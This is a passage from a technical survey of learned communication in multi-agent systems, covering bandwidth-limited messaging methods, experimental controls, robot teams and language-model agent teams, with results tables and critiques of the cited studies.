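The sender then compares its message vector with a codebook of 16 vectors that all the agents store, and transmits only the number of the closest one, which takes 4 bits. Choosing the closest vector has no useful gradient, so training copies the gradient past this step unchanged. A gate controls whether the agent sends anything at all, and two penalties discourage it from opening too often.

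In the main test, four agents search a 20 × 20 grid for three to five targets, and each agent sees only the 5 × 5 cells around it.

| Method | Success | Bits per episode |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | 13.8% | 0 |
| Random gate with codebook | 22.1% | 1,400 |
| Fixed schedule | 26.5% | 850 |
| Information bottleneck alone | 28.8% | 2,616 |
| Attention | 31.5% | 2,200 |
| Full sharing | 35.2% | 2,800 |
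| Learned gate with codebook | 38.8% | 800 |

The fixed schedule used about as many bits as the learned gate, but its success rate was 12 points lower. This suggests that a learned gate can find better moments to send than a fixed schedule can.

The result for full sharing is harder to interpret. Agents that know everything can act as if they knew less, so the codebook's advantage must come from easier learning, not better information. The full-sharing baseline also can't have sent complete observations at every step. The codebook team sent 200 messages per episode, or 50 per agent, so an episode must last at least 50 steps. If all four agents reported at every step, 2,800 bits would allow at most 14 bits per report, which is less than one bit for each of the 25 cells.

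A tighter gate reduced traffic to 200 bits but cut success to 18.9 per cent, not far above the rate without communication. Farooq and Iqbal state the bandwidth limit as one that must hold at all times, but they enforce it only on average. With their usual penalty, the average violation was 8 per cent. Adjusting the penalty during training, much as Khan and Subramanian adjust their price μ, reduced the average violation to less than 2 per cent.

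*Decoupling Communication from Policy* finds another reason why small messages hurt. In many networks, the numbers an agent sends are the same ones it uses to choose its action, so shrinking the message also leaves the agent less room to think about its own situation. The paper's method, SLIM, gives messages a separate, narrow path. It also defines a budget β for comparing methods:

σ × k × d ≤ β,

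where σ is the fraction of the team that receives each message, k is the number of rounds per step, and d is how many numbers a message contains. The budgets ranged from 1 to 64. The table gives results for the largest, averaged over four training runs. TarMAC and CommFormer both use attention, which lets a receiver weight some messages more than others.

| Task | CommNet | IC3Net | TarMAC | CommFormer | SLIM |
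|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a hidden prey (steps, fewer is better) | 24.78 | 20.14 | 17.86 | 14.06 | 12.57 |
| Cross a junction without seeing other cars (success) | 77.0% | 80.6% | 71.0% | 96.0% | 97.2% |
| Reach separate goals without colliding (reward) | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.64 | – | 0.81 |

SLIM's advantage grew as the budget shrank. Cutting its messages from 64 numbers to 8 lengthened the search for the prey by only about half a step. In the third task, which normally has four agents, SLIM scored 0.95 with 20 agents, while TarMAC scored 0.02. Even the smallest budget is fairly large, though, because a single number normally takes 32 bits, enough for eight of Farooq and Iqbal's messages.

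MARC, the method in *Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning* (Pina, De Silva and Artaud, 2026), compresses messages after the network has produced them. It uses the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites a message of ten numbers as a sum of ten waves. At 40 per cent compression, the sender transmits only six of these terms, and the receiver uses them to rebuild an approximate message. To make messages informative, the training loss includes the squared error of a network that predicts an agent's next observation from earlier observations and messages. Performance fell as compression increased, but in one StarCraft battle a team with compressed messages still did much better than one that sent no messages.

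### Did the messages make the difference?

A team with a message channel may do better for reasons unrelated to the messages, and some tests require little communication. In one StarCraft battle, with three units against five, Pina and colleagues found that every method learned to win. Messages sped up learning with QMIX, one of their two basic algorithms, but were less useful with VDN, the other. Amoh and colleagues tested the parts of their method on the same battle after limited training, so the method's higher win rates may partly reflect faster learning.

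Pina and colleagues also ran a test in which the need for coordination varied. Four agents hunted two moving prey on a 7 × 7 grid. The team earned 20 points when two agents struck together and lost points when one struck alone. This penalty was set at 2, 3 or 4 points. Teams that did not communicate coped when the penalty was 2 but failed when it was 3 or 4. MARC and CommNet succeeded at all three penalties. TarMAC and MASIA, another method with messages, succeeded only when the penalty was 2.

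Pina and colleagues conclude that communication is necessary when the penalty is high, but their result shows only that the silent teams failed to learn a good policy. One may still exist, since even with a penalty of 4, striking is worthwhile if a partner joins in more than one time in six. Agents that learn among partners acting at random rarely get such help, so they may learn to leave the prey alone.

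A silent team also needs a memory for the comparison to be fair. The silent agents of Pina and colleagues have recurrent networks, so they can remember what they saw. SLIM has no silent baseline. Its agents store all past messages, including their own, which helps them remember where they have already looked when they search for the prey. Some of the benefit of storing messages may therefore come from memory rather than communication.

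Messages can look meaningful even when no agent uses them. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes positive signalling, where a message depends on what the sender sees or does, from positive listening, where a message changes what the receiver does. Lowe and colleagues trained pairs of agents on one-step games with random payoffs, in which the agents could exchange messages before acting. Each agent had its own reward, so the pairs were not strictly teams.

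The messages revealed what the sender was about to do. In games where each agent had two actions, the mutual information between an agent's message and its action was 0.202. But it was still 0.198 when agents received random messages instead of the real ones, so the correlation can't have come from agents learning that signalling was useful. It arose because one network produced both the message and the action. With separate networks, the mutual information fell to 0.028.

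Lowe and colleagues then changed one message at a time and measured the effect on the receiver's choice. In 89 per cent of these games, and in 99.9 per cent of games with eight actions, the effect was close to the minimum. The receiver could already work out from the payoffs most of what it could learn from the message.

Other measures of listening can be misleading in a similar way. *Learning Emergent Discrete Message Communication for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2021) tests how well a classifier can predict an agent's actions from the messages it receives. Messages made of bits did nearly as well as continuous messages on this measure. But two agents near the same prey may send similar messages and make similar moves, so the classifier could predict one agent's moves from the other's messages even if neither listens to the other.

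One response is to train agents for the missing behaviour. Eccles and colleagues add incentives for signalling and listening, which makes the joint exploration problem easier. Amoh and colleagues reward messages for changing the receiver's choice of action, in addition to their value score. However, a message can change that choice for the worse, so influence alone does not make it useful.

The other reply is to use better controls, each of which tests a different explanation for a team's success.

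| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| A silent team with the same memory | The agents' own past observations, or a fixed convention, are enough |
| A baseline with an equally large network | The extra network capacity helps, not the messages |
| Random or scheduled messages with the same number of bits | The timing of messages doesn't matter |
| Random messages in place of real ones during training | The content of messages doesn't matter |
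| Changing one message while keeping everything else the same | The receiver ignores the messages |
| A team that sees everything | There was little to gain from communication |

Network size matters because, as *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) notes, a channel's extra capacity can help agents learn even if they never use the channel to communicate. Farooq and Iqbal tested this by enlarging the full-sharing team's network, which raised its success only from 35.2 to 36.1 per cent. *HiComm* (2026) compares its teams with both a silent team and one that sees everything, and measures how much information each receiver gets per episode. Researchers now use similar controls for teams of language models, where *Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough* (2026) finds that messages help on some benchmarks and hurt on another.

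### When the channel differs from training

Lowe and colleagues advise against relying on tests that switch off the channel after training to see whether messages matter, because neural networks are sensitive to unfamiliar inputs. An agent that has always received messages may fail when they all become zero, even if they contained nothing useful. For the same reason, a robot whose radio breaks may do worse than one that never had a radio.

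Farooq and Iqbal give the most encouraging evidence on faulty channels. When one message in five was lost, their team of agents kept 85 per cent of its performance, or a success rate of about 33 per cent. When losses came in bursts, it kept 78 per cent, or about 30 per cent success. Both success rates are more than twice the silent team's, but they come from a single simulated task.

The other studies leave this question open. Pina and colleagues call their channel lossy because it compresses messages, but every message arrives, and compression was also present during training. SLIM's budget does not account for delays, lost packets or the extra data that real networks add to each message. Wittner (2026), in *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, finds that no method is best for every problem, and calls for standard benchmarks and greater robustness under realistic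 conditions.

Designers can prepare agents for a poor channel by including its faults in training, as DIAL does with noise. Similarly, a planner can assume a mediocre link.

Changing partners can disrupt agents as much as changing the channel. Farooq and Iqbal trained a new policy from scratch for each team size, so their results don't show whether agents can cope when a member joins or leaves. A newcomer that learned a different code would face the problem that Allen and colleagues studied, but would probably lack the known model that let their agents check what a message meant.

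### What learning offers and what it can't guarantee

Learning can be used for tasks where nobody could write down the tables P and O, such as finding a way through a building from pictures. It also works for larger teams than exact planning does. After training, an agent can choose a message with a quick calculation, without maintaining the growing tree that Dec-Comm requires.

The computation moves to the training stage, where it can be considerable. The experiments in *Decoupling Communication from Policy* involved about 600 training runs and more than 5,000 hours on graphics processors, or roughly 8 hours per run. Agents also make many mistakes while learning by trial and error, so most of this training has to happen in simulation.

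Learned methods mostly lack a guarantee about the result. Amoh and colleagues prove that their training approaches a stationary point, where no small change to the network improves the training objective to first order. Such a point can be a trap like the one in the site-inspection example, where the team improves only if both agents change at once.

Pina and colleagues also give a convergence theorem, but it contains a sign error. In the theorem, the distance between the learned and the best values is at most λ × (T − p) × G, where T − p is the number of predictions and G is a bound on the squared prediction error. Because λ is defined as −1 / (T − p), this upper limit equals −G, but a distance can't be negative.

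None of the five neural methods from 2026 offers a guarantee comparable to those of Dec-Comm, the coordinator's equations or Liu and colleagues' learning algorithm. None of the experiments measures how far the learned policy falls short of an exact optimum. The two-defender problem would allow such a test, because it is small and its optimal value is known for every communication penalty that Sudhakara and colleagues tried.

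## Do the models fit robot teams and teams of language models?

A Dec-POMDP gives every agent one action per step, and all steps have the same length. Real robots' actions vary in duration. One robot may need ten seconds to reach a room and another a minute, and making the first wait for the second wastes time. *Planning for Decentralized Control of Multiple Robots Under Uncertainty* (Amato, Konidaris and colleagues, 2014) therefore uses macro-actions, which are actions that can last many steps, such as "go to depot 1".

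A macro-action specifies the situations in which a robot may start it, a rule for what the robot does while it lasts, and a condition for ending it. A robot chooses its next macro-action when its current one ends, while its teammates continue with theirs. The planner only has to combine programs that engineers have already written for driving or lifting.

Macro-actions, which can each last several steps, make planning much easier. With 2 possible observations, a policy for 12 single steps has 4,095 decision points. If each macro-action lasts 3 steps and ends with one of 2 observations, a policy for the same 12 steps has only 15. However, the planner can only combine the macro-actions it has, so the best plan it can find may be worse than the best plan made of single steps.

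Messages fit the models less well. In *Learning Multi-Robot Decentralized Macro-Action-Based Policies via a Centralized Q-Net* (2019), a robot updates the observation it uses to make choices only when its macro-action ends. A call for help that arrives halfway through a long drive would then have no effect until the drive is over, unless the designer lets such a call end the drive early.

### Three robots in a warehouse

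Amato and colleagues tested their planner on iRobot Creates, which are small wheeled robots. The robots had to fetch boxes from two depots without knowing what was in them. One robot could push a small box, but a large box needed two. With three robots, the problem had about 1.26 billion states. The planner computed all the policies beforehand, and each robot then acted alone. There were three versions:

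- **No communication.** Two robots went to different depots. One found a large box and waited beside it. The other delivered a small box, went looking for more work, saw its partner waiting and helped.
- **Signals within about a metre.** A robot that found a large box went to a waiting room between the depots and signalled to the next robot it met there.
- **Lights.** A robot that found a large box switched on a red light, which was visible from the waiting room, and another robot came to help. Software simulated the light.

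The signals and colours had no preset meanings, but acquired them as the planner searched for a good joint plan. The results describe what the robots did but include no scores, so they don't show how much the signals helped. The planner also kept a limited number of candidate plans at each stage, so it could have missed the best combination of macro-actions.

### Exploring with an unreliable radio

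*Decentralized Multi-Robot Exploration with Probabilistic Peer Intent and Multi-hop Plan Propagation* (2026) describes hardware trials with three TurtleBot3 robots in unfamiliar indoor spaces. Each robot mapped its surroundings with a laser scanner limited to 1.5 metres and exchanged plans with its teammates. The robots mapped all the test spaces using the same planner as in simulation. The trials show that the method works on real robots, but not how much exchanging plans contributed.

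Sometimes a robot has to make a detour to get back in touch with its team. In *Communication-Constrained Multi-Robot Exploration With Adaptive Communication Windows* (2026), each robot regularly estimates how much effort it would take to re-establish contact, and tries only if the effort is small. In a Dec-POMDP-Com, the decision would also depend on what the robot has to report. A robot that has found the only open route through a building may have good reason to make a long detour, but a rule based on effort alone would prevent it from doing so.

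In *DM³-Nav* (2026), simulated robots with a radio range of 5 metres each decide where to explore using the last positions they received from their neighbours, without negotiating. Auctions and similar methods need rounds of messages or up-to-date positions, which such a short-range radio can't guarantee.

### What the robot models leave out

Amato and colleagues assume all the robots know the model, including how often a drive takes longer than expected. They suggest engineers could measure this by running each macro-action many times. That is practical in a warehouse, but not in a collapsed building that the robots will enter once.

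The model also fixes the number of agents. If a robot breaks down, the others need to find out, and they need a plan for a smaller team. A planner can add a "broken" condition for each robot to the state, which multiplies the number of states by up to 8 for a team of three. This doesn't prepare the team for a new robot with different abilities.

Finally, a single reward has to cover delivery time, battery charge, wear and the risk of a collision. Someone must decide how many minutes of delay are as bad as a damaged robot, and the best plan can depend on the answer, as the two defenders' best plan depended on the penalty for an exchange. A designer who can't decide how much to penalise a message can limit messages instead, but then has to choose the limit.

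### Two programmers who never talk

Researchers have also started to model teams of language models as Dec-POMDPs. *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) treats an agent's prompt as its observation and its complete written response as its action. The team receives one reward for the combined result. The state includes things the agents can't see, such as what the user wants, and the horizon is the maximum number of turns.

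The training method MAGRPO has the team attempt each task several times and compares each score with the average. If four attempts earn 2, 4, 4 and 6 points, training makes both agents' responses in the last attempt more likely and both responses in the first less likely, regardless of which agent caused the difference in score.

In the coding experiment, one agent wrote a helper function and the other wrote the main function that was supposed to use it. Each agent had 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), and the single model had 7 billion. HumanEval is a standard set of programming problems, and CoopHumanEval contains problems that are easy to divide.

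| Team | Tests passed, HumanEval | Tests passed, CoopHumanEval | Seconds, CoopHumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 64.8% | 63.4% | 1.4 |
| One model, trained | 65.6% | 66.7% | 1.4 |
| Two models, no messages | 42.5% | 40.1% | 1.1 |
| Main programmer reads the helper's code | 56.4% | 55.2% | 2.0 |
| One round of discussion | 41.2% | 41.9% | 2.8 |
| MAGRPO, no messages | 61.6% | 71.2% | 1.5 |
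| MAGRPO with error reports | 68.4% | 75.0% | 2.5 |

The untrained pair did hardly any better with discussion than without it. Each agent adapted its code to the other's previous version, so the two new versions could fail to match again. When only the main programmer adapted, the pair's test pass rate was about 14 percentage points higher.

The trained pair passed more tests than any untrained pair, even though it exchanged no messages. Training had given the agents compatible behaviour, much as a planner gives robots a joint policy. Without error reports, though, the pair beat the trained single model only on the problems chosen because they divide well. The experiment also didn't include a trained pair that could exchange messages, so it doesn't show how much messages would help.

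### Adding messages and a limited memory

The Dec-POMDP in *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration* (Chen, Liu and Amato, 2026) includes messages in the agents' responses. It also limits the length of a response and the context window, which is the amount of text a model can take into account at once. An agent's history has to fit in this window.

The BCMAAC method adds a small recurrent network that summarises what an agent knows. In training, the network learns to predict the partner's next action and hidden facts about the task, the two things an agent in a Dec-POMDP has to estimate. The next table gives success rates for the Minecraft, phone and file tasks, and scores for matching the correct answer in the two research tasks. The second column shows results for the better of two untrained teams that had only instructions for working together.

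| Task | One trained agent | Instructions only | Trained pair | Trained pair with BCMAAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gather resources in Minecraft | 70.1% | 0% | 78.4% | 92.8% |
| Build a bridge in Minecraft | 30.1% | 0% | 80.6% | 94.4% |
| Research in several languages | 51.9% | 37.3% | 45.1% | 53.2% |
| Research with several sources | 19.7% | 18.0% | 47.6% | 58.5% |
| Operate a phone | 55.8% | 33.0% | 59.2% | 77.5% |
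| Edit files | 66.9% | 25.3% | 58.9% | 73.0% |

In the file task, one agent could only read files and the other could only edit them. The editor could not use a file's location until the reader had reported it in an earlier turn. The mission had only four turns, so these handovers took up much of it, and a single agent that could both read and edit did better than the ordinary trained pair. The same was true of research in several languages.

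BCMAAC scored highest throughout, but some of the test sets were tiny. The file test had only 13 tasks, so each task counts for 7.7 percentage points, more than BCMAAC's 6.1-point lead over a single agent. The bridge test used only three maps.

*Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026) trains small language models to choose macro-actions from a menu, as the warehouse robots did.

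### What a message costs a language model

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or parts of words. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) counts a message of m tokens as about 2m tokens, because the sender writes it and the receiver reads it. In a large team, reading accounts for most of the tokens. If each of ten agents sends a 500-token report to all the others, the team writes 5,000 tokens and reads 45,000. An agent with room for 8,000 tokens of messages in its context window can read at most 16 such reports.

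A short message may also take more work to understand. In *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026), one agent had an error code and another had a manual that listed a yes-or-no repair decision for each code. The second agent could send the whole manual in compressed form, or the first could ask for the entry it needed. A manual with 1,024 entries fitted into 256 tokens, but the first agent found the correct entry in only 22 of 25 cases when it had 4,096 tokens for reasoning, and in all 25 when it had 32,768. When the first agent asked for the entry instead, it got all 25 right with 4,096 tokens for reasoning and a limit of 64 tokens for messages.

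The cost C in a Dec-POMDP-Com depends only on which message an agent sends. For a language model, the full cost of a message also depends on the reader and the task, and a designer may not know that cost beforehand.

Agents can learn to save tokens without a formula for token use. In *Agent Q-Mix* (2026), each agent chooses from a set of ways to communicate, and the team learns to communicate more on hard problems. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, the team used 112,000 tokens, compared with 97,000 for a single agent and between 471,000 and 2.71 million for other teams.

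### One agent or several?

Robots have to be separate because they are in different places, but language-model agents are often separate only because someone has divided the work. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, argue that dividing the work can't add information, because the agents' messages contain no more about the answer than the full context they are based on. A single agent that uses its context perfectly therefore does at least as well as a team. A team can match a single agent that overlooks facts in a long or confusing text.

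Tran and Kiela compared one agent with five team designs on questions that require several facts. With 500 tokens for reasoning, the single agent answered 39.0 per cent correctly on average, two debating agents 38.0 per cent, and a chain of agents 37.6 per cent. With only 100 tokens, the debaters scored 37.0 per cent and the single agent 29.0 per cent, but Tran and Kiela note that none of the designs produced useful reasoning with so few tokens.

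Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested agents on longer tasks in which they use tools. They ran 260 combinations of model, benchmark and team design, with an average budget of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt. The table gives average success rates for a single agent and three of the four team designs.

| Task | One agent | Team without messages | Team with a coordinator | Everyone talks to everyone |
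|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | about 55% | 63.1% | 60.9% |
| Web research | 31.8% | about 21% | 31.9% | 34.7% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | about 56% | 62.1% | 66.4% |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 56.8% | 17.0% | 28.2% | 33.2% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | 44.4% | 50.6% | 49.4% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% | 27.8% | – |

Messages helped the teams in every task except the last, but a team wasn't always better than a single agent. In the crafting task, discussion almost doubled a team's success rate, yet a single agent did far better than teams with or without discussion. It could look up a recipe, move the materials and craft the object in three turns. A team with a coordinator split the recipe, the inventory and the crafting among three agents, although any of them could have done all three. In financial analysis, by contrast, agents could study news, company filings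 and operations at the same time. A Dec-POMDP can show how much messages help a given team, but the decision to divide the work comes before the model.

Kim and colleagues suggest that teams rarely help once a single agent succeeds more than 45 per cent of the time. The office tasks are an exception. The rule is also less certain than they suggest, because the result that passed their strictest statistical check was instead that tasks that are easy for one agent tend to be easy for teams. All the models date from 2025 or earlier. Stronger models will exceed 45 per cent on more tasks, but they may also be better at working together.

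The study's evidence is even weaker for a second conclusion, that messages beyond about 0.39 per turn add little. Multiplying messages per turn by turns gives about 11 messages per task for each of the three designs that used messages. These designs differed mainly in how many turns they took, so comparing them can't show what happens when a team sends more messages.

### Messages that don't help

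*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of coding agents that couldn't see each other's work but could message each other at any time. Each agent had to add a different feature to its own copy of the same program. A pair succeeded if the changes could be merged and both features passed their tests. Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded in about 25 per cent of cases, roughly half the rate of a single agent that added both features.

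Messages led to fewer conflicting edits but did not raise the success rate. Some agents ignored direct questions, sent information too late to be useful, or duplicated work after their partner had warned them it was already under way. *Silo-Bench* (2026) reports a similar pattern in 1,620 experiments, in which agents readily exchanged information but often failed to combine it.

Communication can also fail because a message contains the wrong information. Chu and Shen describe one agent that knows which of two connectors a customer ordered and another that knows which one arrived. If both types are equally likely, each agent correctly reports a 50 per cent chance that they match, whatever it has seen. Combining these reports therefore can't show whether the connectors match, but naming the connectors can. In a larger version with 60 cases, combining the agents' probabilities gave 44 correct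 answers, while sending the specifications gave 60. Goldman and Zilberstein's result about sending observations explains why the specifications were enough, as long as the reader uses them correctly.

### What can the agents assume about each other?

A shared reward is the easiest of the models' main assumptions to carry over, because developers can give the whole team one score. Making that score measure what they want is harder. In a writing test of MAGRPO, part of the reward depended on the length of the summaries and the number of linking words. *Improving LLM Collaboration via Multi-Agent Preference Learning* (2026) instead trains teams with a model that compares their joint solutions, so nobody has to write a formula for quality.

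Policies agreed in advance are less common. Robots can load policies that one planner has computed jointly, but most language models are trained separately and only later put in a team. Joint training makes language models fit the decision model better, though *History Matters* (2026) points out that such methods usually fix who takes part and how their outputs are combined. An agent trained in one arrangement may be unable to predict what will happen in another.

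Promises matter more when agents have no agreed policies. In Goldman and Zilberstein's model, an agent gains nothing by announcing what it will do, because its partner already knows its policy. The coding agents in *CooperBench* had no agreed policies, so promises could have helped them coordinate, but the agents sometimes broke them.

Unreliable senders also make silence less informative, as a faulty radio does. In one of Chu and Shen's tests, the language model Gemma was supposed to pass on an error code but left it out in 32 of 50 cases. If agent 1 in the two-site example failed to report B as often, and each message took 5 points off the team's score, the plan to speak only about B would average 7.54 points instead of 8.5. The team would lose nearly two-thirds of its gain from communicating.
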